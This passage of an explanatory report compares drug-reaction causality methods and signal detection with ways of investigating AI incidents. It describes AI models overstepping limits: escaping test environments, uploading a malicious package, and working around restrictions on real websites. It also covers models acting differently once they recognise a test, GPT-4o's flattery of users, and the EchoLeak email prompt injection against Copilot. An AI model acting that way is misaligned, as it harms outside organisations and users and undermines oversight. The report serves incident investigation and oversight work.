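Odds of 3.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or 78%. The woman did not take the antibiotic again, so there is no rechallenge result to change these odds. If rashes return on rechallenge in 80% of antibiotic cases but only 4% of viral ones, a returning rash would have a ratio of 20. It would raise the odds to 72 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

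The Bayesian calculation uses details that the Naranjo scale leaves out. The scale gives two points for any event that starts after the first dose, whether on day 6 or day 60, while the likelihood ratio depends on how well the delay fits each explanation. Improvement after stopping the drug adds a full point on the Naranjo scale but hardly changes the Bayesian result, because a viral rash would have faded almost as often as a drug rash.

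Lane and colleagues argue that assessors can use these percentages without having measured them, because a probability can express a person's degree of belief, informed by whatever data exist. Under their definition, an assessor who gives a 78% probability that the antibiotic caused the rash would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 78 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it did. When a number is hard to estimate, they recommend running the calculation with both ends of its plausible range. If viral rashes affect 16% of such patients instead of 4%, the final probability drops from 78% to 47%, so an assessor who can't choose between those figures knows to look up the rate of viral rashes.

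Lane and four co-authors, including Naranjo, also argue that people who avoid numbers still weigh uncertain evidence, only less consistently, and that no other available technique met basic criteria for the task. But the method has not been widely adopted in clinics. LiverTox describes it as too statistical for clinical practice and notes that it requires data on how often the injury occurs with and without the drug. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* likewise attributes its low acceptance to the complex calculations.

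### How far assessors agree

If a method works as intended, different assessors should reach the same grade from the same file. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. By a common convention, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial".

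Naranjo's own team reported that raters agreed much more when they used the questions. Mouton and colleagues put agreement between pairs of raters at 0.21 to 0.37 with unaided judgement and 0.69 to 0.86 with the algorithm, though LiverTox gives a lower range for the algorithm, 0.64 to 0.71. The raters worked from published case reports, which tend to be more complete than routine ones. Two later comparisons found about the same agreement with Naranjo as with expert judgement. In a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, summarized in LiverTox, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.17 with Naranjo and 0.71 with RUCAM, a scale specific to liver injury. Questions written for one kind of harm may therefore work better than general ones, although LiverTox also reports that doctors rarely use RUCAM, partly because many of its items are open to interpretation.

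Gallagher and colleagues studied children in hospital, some of whom developed fever and a low white cell count after each of several courses of chemotherapy. The team unanimously judged that the drugs had definitely caused these reactions, but the Naranjo scores fell short of the 9 points required for a "definite" rating. The team therefore built the Liverpool tool, a flowchart in which each answer determines the next question. In this tool, an earlier reaction to the same drug counts as much as a positive rechallenge.

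Seven members of the team tested the final version on three sets of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.48 on 40 cases that had helped to shape the tool, 0.43 on 37 published case reports, and 0.60 on 40 new cases from their hospital study. When the same people used Naranjo, kappa was 0.45 on the first set and 0.44 on the new cases. On the new cases, pairs of raters gave identical grades about as often with either method, roughly 63% to 90% of the time. Kappa was lower for Naranjo because 98% of its grades were "possible" or "probable", so raters would often have matched by chance.

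These results were promising, but the raters had designed the tool themselves. An earlier version had scored only 0.27 and 0.13 on two sets of ten cases, and Gallagher and colleagues could not fully explain why the final version did better. They asked for independent tests.

### Why the flowchart did worse in Cape Town

Mouton and colleagues compared WHO-UMC with the Liverpool tool on 48 drug-event pairs from adult wards in four South African hospitals. The four experienced raters were a physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two clinical pharmacists. For each case, two raters chosen at random used WHO-UMC and the other two used the Liverpool tool, so nobody judged the same case twice.

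The raters agreed more often using WHO-UMC, the looser method, than using the Liverpool tool, a more explicit flowchart. They chose the same category in 34 of the 48 cases with WHO-UMC and in 22 with the Liverpool tool. Kappa was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the Liverpool tool, less than half of what the tool's developers had achieved on their new cases.

Part of the explanation is that a rater using the Liverpool flowchart may never reach the questions on rechallenge or previous reactions to the drug, depending on the earlier answers. This information played no part in about half of the Liverpool assessments. A rater using WHO-UMC could consider everything in the file.

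The flowchart also still depended on judgement at two branching points. The first was how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event. The odds of answering "low" were about five times higher for the physician and the pharmacologist than for the pharmacists. Naranjo's team had seen a similar split in 1981, when pharmacists and physicians disagreed most about alternative causes. The second was whether objective evidence supported the mechanism of the reaction. Raters answered "yes" nine times, and seven of those answers came from the same pharmacist.

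Some cases had no clear route through the chart, for instance when the patient had died, nobody had stopped the drug, or two drugs might have contributed to the reaction. All four raters also felt that the chart led them towards "probable" in cases they considered definite. In three cases, including a low blood sugar after insulin, both WHO-UMC raters chose "definite" and both Liverpool raters chose "probable". This affects the accuracy of the grades, but it can't explain much of the disagreement between raters using the same method, because each pair agreed in those three cases.

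The comparison was somewhat uneven because the raters already knew how to assess cases by expert judgement but knew the Liverpool tool only from a training session with ten cases. They also worked in the same department, which may have led them to judge cases similarly.

Raters agreed less when using WHO-UMC in the study by Varallo and colleagues. A pharmacist with eight years of experience in drug safety and three final-year pharmacy students with 12 hours of training assessed 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital using ten methods, including Naranjo, WHO-UMC and the Liverpool tool. Kappa across all four raters ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, with WHO-UMC sharing the top score, the Liverpool tool at 0.29 and Naranjo at 0.20. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap with so few cases, but no method achieved better than "fair" agreement. WHO-UMC scored 0.61 in Cape Town, and the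 gap between the two studies suggests that written categories can't make up for inexperience, although the cases also differed.

### Language models as assessors

Because people answer the same question differently, researchers have tried giving the questions to language models. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) used 150 reports, 140 of them from the FDA's drug database, to test models trained on medical text. Using the Naranjo questions, the best model reached the same final category as two human experts in 63% of cases, but matched their exact score in only 36 of the 150 (24%).

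The model agreed with the experts most often on questions where the report usually contained nothing to interpret. Agreement was above 80% on rechallenge, placebo and drug levels, for example, compared with about 53% to 64% on timing, alternative causes and objective evidence. The model also tended to give confident answers where the experts chose "unknown".

These figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because Heckmann and colleagues chose their models in January 2025, and the largest had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The human benchmark is also odd, because the two experts agreed on every question in all 150 reports. No group of raters in Liverpool, Cape Town or Brazil came close to that level of agreement.

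Ha and colleagues used newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign WHO-UMC categories to 337 drug-event pairs. Agreement with the experts' majority verdict ranged from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the model and the prompt. The three experts reached a kappa of 0.76 among themselves, but only after missing the team's target in an initial trial and discussing how to interpret the criteria. The best model configuration did well on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely" but poorly on "possible", which applies when the drug and something else are both credible explanations. Its answers were very consistent, with a kappa of 0.92 across five runs on the same cases. Using a model can therefore remove much of the variation between raters, but the model may still disagree with experts about the hardest cases.

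### What a grade is worth

An assessment leaves a record that other people can check. If a second doctor doubts that the woman had a virus, they can change the answer to question 5 and see the grade move from "possible" to "probable". According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Documenting causality assessments*, its software for managing reports, VigiFlow, has fields for four assessment methods and lets a national centre that disagrees with the original reporter add its own assessment alongside the first. Keeping both is useful because it preserves the disagreement. Mouton and colleagues note that some researchers consider disagreement valuable information and object to methods that suppress it.

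The grade expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence. Even the liver network's percentages measure how confident its experts are. To turn a grade into a measured probability, researchers would have to know how often the drug really was the cause in cases with that grade, and they almost never find out. If a hospital has graded 100 reactions as "probable", nobody can say whether drugs caused 95 of them or 55, even if its assessors largely agreed on the grades. Lane and colleagues say that the inputs to their own method, such as how soon antibiotic rashes usually appear, can be tested, but the final verdict on one patient cannot.

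## How could the cause of a single AI incident be tested?

Engineers can sometimes test the suspected cause of a single AI incident. If they still have the version that failed and the inputs it received, they can rerun the incident with one thing changed and see whether the failure goes away.

### The five kinds of evidence in software

Each kind of evidence that drug assessors use has a counterpart in AI, and timing has the closest one. Suppose the vendor of the clinic's assistant installed an update on Monday night and the doubled prescription appeared on Tuesday. The update could be the cause, unless the clinic finds doubled doses from the week before. Investigators can date an update to the minute from a change log, whereas a patient may not remember which day a rash began.

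Earlier knowledge comes from past incidents and from the developer's documents, such as the system card that many developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and known faults. As in medicine, relying on earlier knowledge makes new faults easier to miss.

Engineers can do the equivalent of a dechallenge by rolling the software back to an earlier version and seeing whether the failure stops. If the doubled doses stop, something in the update probably contributed to them. But a software failure, like a rash, can stop for unrelated reasons, such as the clinic correcting its patient records on the same day. Engineers can rule that out by running both versions on the same recorded inputs. This comparison isn't possible with a drug, because a patient can't both take it and not take it at the same time.

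For rechallenge, engineers restore the change and see whether the failure returns. They can do this without risk to patients by using a copy of the assistant that isn't connected to a pharmacy, and they can switch the change on and off as often as they like.

Investigators can test alternative causes by replay, which means running the system again on the incident's recorded inputs, either unchanged or with one factor altered. For example, an engineer who suspects that a duplicated record led an AI assistant to write the wrong dose can delete the duplicate and run the assistant again. If it then writes the right dose, the duplicate contributed to the error, though other factors may have too. A drug assessor who suspects that a virus, rather than the drug, harmed a patient can only look for signs of the virus.

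### A replay with edited evidence

A detailed example is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. In their written reasoning, the models regularly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic took this reasoning to reflect what the models believed, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

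In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In September Anthropic tested whether the model had done this only because it believed it was in a simulation. Researchers edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the record, then reran it from there. If that explanation was right, evidence that its surroundings were real should have stopped it.

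When such evidence appeared just before the model committed to the upload, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. The share of runs in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. After reading that line, the model never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

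Another edit added a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

Anthropic concluded that the model's own statements did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it considers forms of misalignment. The configuration mistake still contributed, since the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet. An annotator who read only the July account might have recorded just the configuration mistake.

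The edited records used in these reruns could not fully reproduce the original environment. Each rerun started partway through a record, so the model may sometimes have been continuing bad behaviour already in it. The reruns also could not show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause.

### How many replays are enough?

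Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same patient record might produce the right dose on one run and a doubled dose on the next. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. In most of Anthropic's reruns, the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

If a failure occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, investigators need

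1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

Investigators need about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs. If they see no failures in n replays, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Replays | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure at least once | Highest plausible failure rate if none appears |
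|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

A vendor that replays the clinic's prescription 100 times and sees no doubled dose has learned very little, because the error could still occur at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 10,000 prescriptions a day would double the dose in about ten of them.

Testing a rollback takes even more runs, because investigators have to compare two rates. Suppose the updated assistant doubles the dose three times in 3,000 runs and the earlier version never does so in 3,000. If both versions were equally prone to the error, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance that all three failures came from the updated one. With five failures against none, that chance would drop to 1 in 32, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, investigators would need about 5,000 runs of each version to expect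 five failures from the updated one.

The number of runs also matters less than how closely they reproduce the conditions of the incident. Replaying one patient's record thousands of times measures the failure rate for that record, which may be very different from the rate for other patients. If the replay leaves out whatever triggered the failure, even a million runs without a failure would not rule out the system as the cause.

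### When nobody can run the incident again

A replay requires the same version, inputs and settings, and often the same surroundings. Investigators may have none of these. The developer may have withdrawn the version that failed, or never released it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, that incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

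Companies also delete logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies stored nothing by default. If the clinic took six weeks to connect the patient's fall with the assistant, the developer might no longer have the exchange. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information for an investigation, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

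The outside world is even harder to preserve. If an agent bought the wrong product from an online shop, the shop's prices and stock may have changed by the next day. Investigators can feed the agent the shop's recorded responses, but only until the agent does something different from the first time. After that, they have to simulate the responses. Anthropic used another Claude model for this in its longer reruns.

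A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a replay as a test, a problem drug assessors do not have when they test whether a drug caused a rash. Anthropic ran newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

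### Which records can test which explanation

Ezell and colleagues describe what investigators should look for in an incident involving an AI agent and which records they would need. Like aviation and the other fields they borrow from, they treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three kinds.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs and connects it to tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools available and the information the agent receives on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are failures to observe or understand something, to make a good decision or to carry one out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for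 visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

The doubled prescription could involve all three.

| Kind of factor | Possible fault | Records that would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded drafts that clinicians approve, or the scaffolding passed on the morning dose twice | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
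| Contextual factor | The patient's kidney results were missing, or a records tool returned an error | User's request, retrieved information, and details of each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error | The assistant overlooked the kidney results, or read them and still chose the wrong dose | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working through a task, can help with every row. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that the traces do not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and Anthropic's July explanation went wrong because it relied on them. To rerun the incident, investigators also need access to the exact version of the model and its settings, such as the random seed.

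The framework's categories only partly match the distinction between misaligned objectives, capability failures and implementation bugs. It counts both misreading a request and manipulating a customer into buying something as cognitive errors by an agent, although only the manipulation suggests a misaligned objective. A bug counts as a system factor if it is in the scaffolding and a contextual factor if it is in a tool. Ezell and colleagues accept some overlap and recommend choosing whichever category helps to find a fix. The framework is therefore more useful for generating explanations to test than for assigning a final label.

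Their case study shows that public information can establish some causes of an incident but not others. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The contextual factor is clear, because the instructions were in an inbox that Copilot could read, and so is the scaffolding's failure to filter them out. It is unclear whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces, which are not public.

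### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far better access when one of its own models went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

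OpenAI explained the failure twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described several changes acting together. The update had combined separate improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores a model's answers during training, making the model more likely to produce answers like those that score well.

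OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably amplified the shift. The company called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

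The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour. The behaviour became noticeable when the new version arrived, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But the change to the system prompt had already reduced much of the problem, which makes the rollback's own effect harder to judge. A doctor who gives an antihistamine on Sunday and stops the antibiotic on Monday has the same difficulty telling why a rash is fading.

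Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before the update, while it was live or after the rollback. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It had run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users while others keep the old one. This is a better comparison than a rollback because both versions are used at the same time and under the same outside conditions. But the test mainly measured whether users liked the answers, and it found that they did. OpenAI launched the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

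The rollback could not show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. Removing them one at a time could also mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward signal can offset ten units of pressure towards flattery, and that the ratings signal and the memory change each add six. Either change would look harmless if tested alone, but together they exceed the limit, and removing either one stops the flattery. An investigator who removed only the ratings signal might therefore name it as the sole cause, while one who removed only the memory change might blame that instead.

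To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of them and test each version for sycophancy. Three changes have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Leaving out one change at a time requires much less training and testing, but it can miss causes when either of two changes would be enough to produce sycophancy on its own. OpenAI usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had some of these versions. Neither account reports such an experiment or an attempt to restore the changes one at a time.

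On the WHO-UMC scale that drug assessors use, the update as a whole would be at least a "probable" cause of the sycophancy, while the signal from user ratings alone would be a "possible" one. Anyone who recorded user ratings as the known cause in an incident database would be claiming more than OpenAI did.

### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders could not have run the GPT-4o experiments, because only OpenAI had the training setup. In other incidents, several organizations each hold part of the evidence. For the doubled prescription, the clinic knows whether it switched on the dose limit, the vendor has the scaffolding logs, and the model's developer knows how the model was trained.

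Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. They propose that incident reports include redacted logs, and that developers keep complete records for investigators who ask. For serious incidents, developers could let investigators work with the model on site.

Even a developer that volunteers information may have reasons to withhold some of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on real websites. The company left out some details and the names of the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore can't check the company's explanations against the full record.

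One way is to give outside assessors access to information the public can't see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, previously had little such access at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

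On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to examine a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether they get anything more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The limit on publication matters for incidents because a model can cause harm before its release. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its pilot lasts four months and involves six people, who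 may publicly explain the limits of their access.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These are serious gaps for an incident investigator, because employees may know about a late change that isn't explained in any log. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice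 of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. A government investigator's authority would not depend on the company's consent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns, which would go considerably further than a six-week pilot.

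Most of these arrangements examine how a company tests and monitors its models in general. METR's agreement to investigate the security-exercise incidents is closer to a crash investigation. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well as conversations with employees, who may share confidential information. Before the investigation began, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which included a fourth incident.

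## What can many reports show that one report cannot?

People outside an AI company can rarely replay an incident, but they can count reports if someone collects them. Drug regulators do this on a large scale. In a task they call signal detection, they search their databases for products and harms that are reported together unusually often.

A raw count of reports is a poor guide to danger. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a study of a veterinary drug, compares two human painkillers as an example. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, but the difference may only be because far more people take paracetamol. The databases don't include people who took a drug without an adverse reaction, so they don't show how many people took it in total.

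Signal detection works around the missing total by comparing reports with other reports. If rash accounts for 6% of the reports about an antibiotic but only 2% of the reports about all other drugs, the combination of that antibiotic and rash shows disproportionality, meaning it appears more often than expected from the rest of the database.

### The two-by-two table

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard calculation, which starts by sorting every report into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented.

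| | Rash | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 14,700 | 15,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two rows' shares of rash reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (300 ÷ 15,000) = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 × 14,700) ÷ (188 × 300) ≈ 3.1

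The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small part of each row. Analysts also want to know whether chance could explain the result, so they calculate a 95% confidence interval:

95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For the antibiotic, the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.7. A common rule flags a pairing if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this pairing counts as a signal. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell. With 3 rashes among 50 reports, the ratio would still be 3.1, but the lower end would drop just below 1.

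Even this rule produces many false alarms. The lower end is above 1 by chance for about 2.5% of pairings with no real link, so a search of 10,000 such pairings could flag up to 250.

Bayesian methods handle small counts by pulling the estimate towards "nothing unusual". They first calculate how many reports would be expected from the totals. The antibiotic appears in 200 of the 15,200 reports and rash in 312, so about 4.1 reports would be expected to mention both. The actual number is 12, which is 2.9 times as many. The methods then shrink this ratio towards 1, and shrink it more when it is based on fewer reports. One simple version adds half a report to both the actual and the expected number. With one actual report and 0.1 expected, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. With 100 actual reports and 10 expected, it falls only from 10 to 9.6.

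### Two signals from one drug

A ratio of 3 does not mean that the antibiotic triples a patient's risk of a rash, because the table would look the same whether the 12 rashes occurred among a thousand patients or a million. The ratio doesn't prove cause either, since the infections could have caused all 12 rashes. Cutroneo and colleagues report only weak to moderate correlations between these ratios and the relative risks measured in controlled studies. They treat a flag as a first screening step, after which someone has to check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports.

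Reports about semaglutide, the active ingredient of the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, have produced one signal that later evidence did not support and one that it did. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide and an ROR of 1.45, with an interval from 1.18 to 1.77, which is enough for a flag. The FDA (2026) began investigating semaglutide and related drugs in July 2023, after receiving reports of its own. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used insurance records to compare about 1.16 million people starting one of these drugs with 1.08 million starting another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers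 to remove the warning about suicide from three weight-loss drugs, which had carried it since approval because of experience with older medicines.

The ratios had varied widely between analyses. For liraglutide, a related drug, the WHO analysis gave an ROR of 0.18 for completed suicide, based on 19 reports. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, which used FDA data, gave 18.1, about a hundred times as high. That figure was based on very few cases, and the paper describes it as probably unstable. The low figure is not evidence that liraglutide prevents suicide, because people may be less likely to report some events than others.

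The signal that held up concerned NAION, an eye condition that can cause sudden loss of vision. It began with eye specialists at a Massachusetts hospital rather than with a ratio. They noticed an unusual cluster of cases among semaglutide users, according to *Sight Unseen*. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025), the agency began receiving Danish patients' cases in the summer of 2024 and had 28 by the end of May 2025.

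Those 28 reports could not show whether semaglutide raised the risk of NAION, or by how much. *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* estimated the increase by following all 424,152 people in Denmark with type 2 diabetes. The rate of NAION was 0.228 cases per 1,000 person-years with semaglutide and 0.093 without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk was 2.19 times as high with semaglutide. The European Medicines Agency weighed this and other evidence and, in *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025), estimated about one additional case for every 10,000 people who take the drug for a year.

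### Publicity, novelty and masking

The ratios depend on what people choose to report, so they can change even when the drug's effects don't. The table below changes the antibiotic example in four ways without increasing the number of patients who get a rash.

| What changes | Rash reports, antibiotic | Rash reports, other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 200 | 300 of 15,000 | 3.0 |
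| Press coverage prompts 12 more reports of rash with the antibiotic | 24 of 212 | 300 of 15,000 | 5.7 |
| The antibiotic is new, and doctors report every event twice as often | 24 of 400 | 300 of 15,000 | 3.0 |
| Another drug becomes notorious for rashes, adding 700 reports | 12 of 200 | 1,000 of 15,700 | 0.9 |
| Patients send 200 more reports of nausea with the antibiotic | 12 of 400 | 300 of 15,000 | 1.5 |

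Publicity about one product can also increase reports about related products. Cutroneo and colleagues note that after cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol drugs called statins, was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle breakdown rose for other statins too. They add that recent studies have found publicity less of a problem for signal detection than people once thought. Plotting the ratio over time can help identify the effect of publicity, because a jump the week after a newspaper story may be due to the story.

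Reports about some drugs peak in the first 18 months after approval, a pattern known as the Weber effect. If reports of all events rise together, the ratio stays at 3.0. A change in the mix of reports distorts it. For instance, if doctors watch a new drug closely for serious reactions and don't report headaches, serious reactions make up an inflated share of the reports.

The last two rows of the table show masking, in which one signal hides another. A notorious drug can raise the background so far that the antibiotic's signal disappears, and many nausea reports can dilute it. Analysts can remove the competing reports and recalculate the ratio, but only if they suspect masking.

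### Testing reports as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapted the idea to systems such as loan algorithms. Their test asks whether reports about a system come disproportionately from one group of people, and it checks again after every new report. It relies on several assumptions:

- The people running the database know what share of the affected population belongs to each group. For a loan algorithm, the population is everyone who applied.
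- Each report is an independent draw from a stable pattern of reporting, although versions of the test can relax this.
- Some groups may report more readily than others, but only within a limit that the analysts choose.

The analysts set a factor, β, and test whether any group's share of reports is more than β times its share of the population. If β is 2 and young men are 10% of the population, the analysts look for evidence that young men send more than 20% of the reports. To infer harm from reports, they assume that no group's ratio of reports to real harms is more than b times the average. A flagged group's risk is then at least β ÷ b times the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40% above average.

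An ordinary statistical test will eventually give a false alarm if someone repeats it after every report. One version of the test limits this risk by imagining a gambler for each group, who starts with one dollar and bets that upcoming reports will come from that group. If the group is not overrepresented, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching N dollars is at most 1 in N. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the risk of any false alarm, the test flags a group only when its gambler reaches 290 dollars.

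Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A later analysis that mapped the risk by age and sex started from 1,991 reports, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. The comparison somewhat favors the test, because Dai and colleagues knew in advance which harm to look for.

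The second, harder experiment used real mortgage decisions on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, with simulated reports and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test with β at 1.2 needed 638 reports on average, and the first group it flagged actually suffered the harm 1.7 times as often as average. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number needed to more than 16,000.

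The team also simulated the reverse, in which people with poor finances complained most. A faster but less rigorous version of the test, with β at 1.6, raised an alarm after 271 reports on average. However, the flagged groups' true risk averaged only 1.05 times the norm. The mathematics guarantees only that a group is overrepresented among reports, and inferring that it is also overrepresented among victims requires an assumption about who complains.

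### Rows and columns for AI

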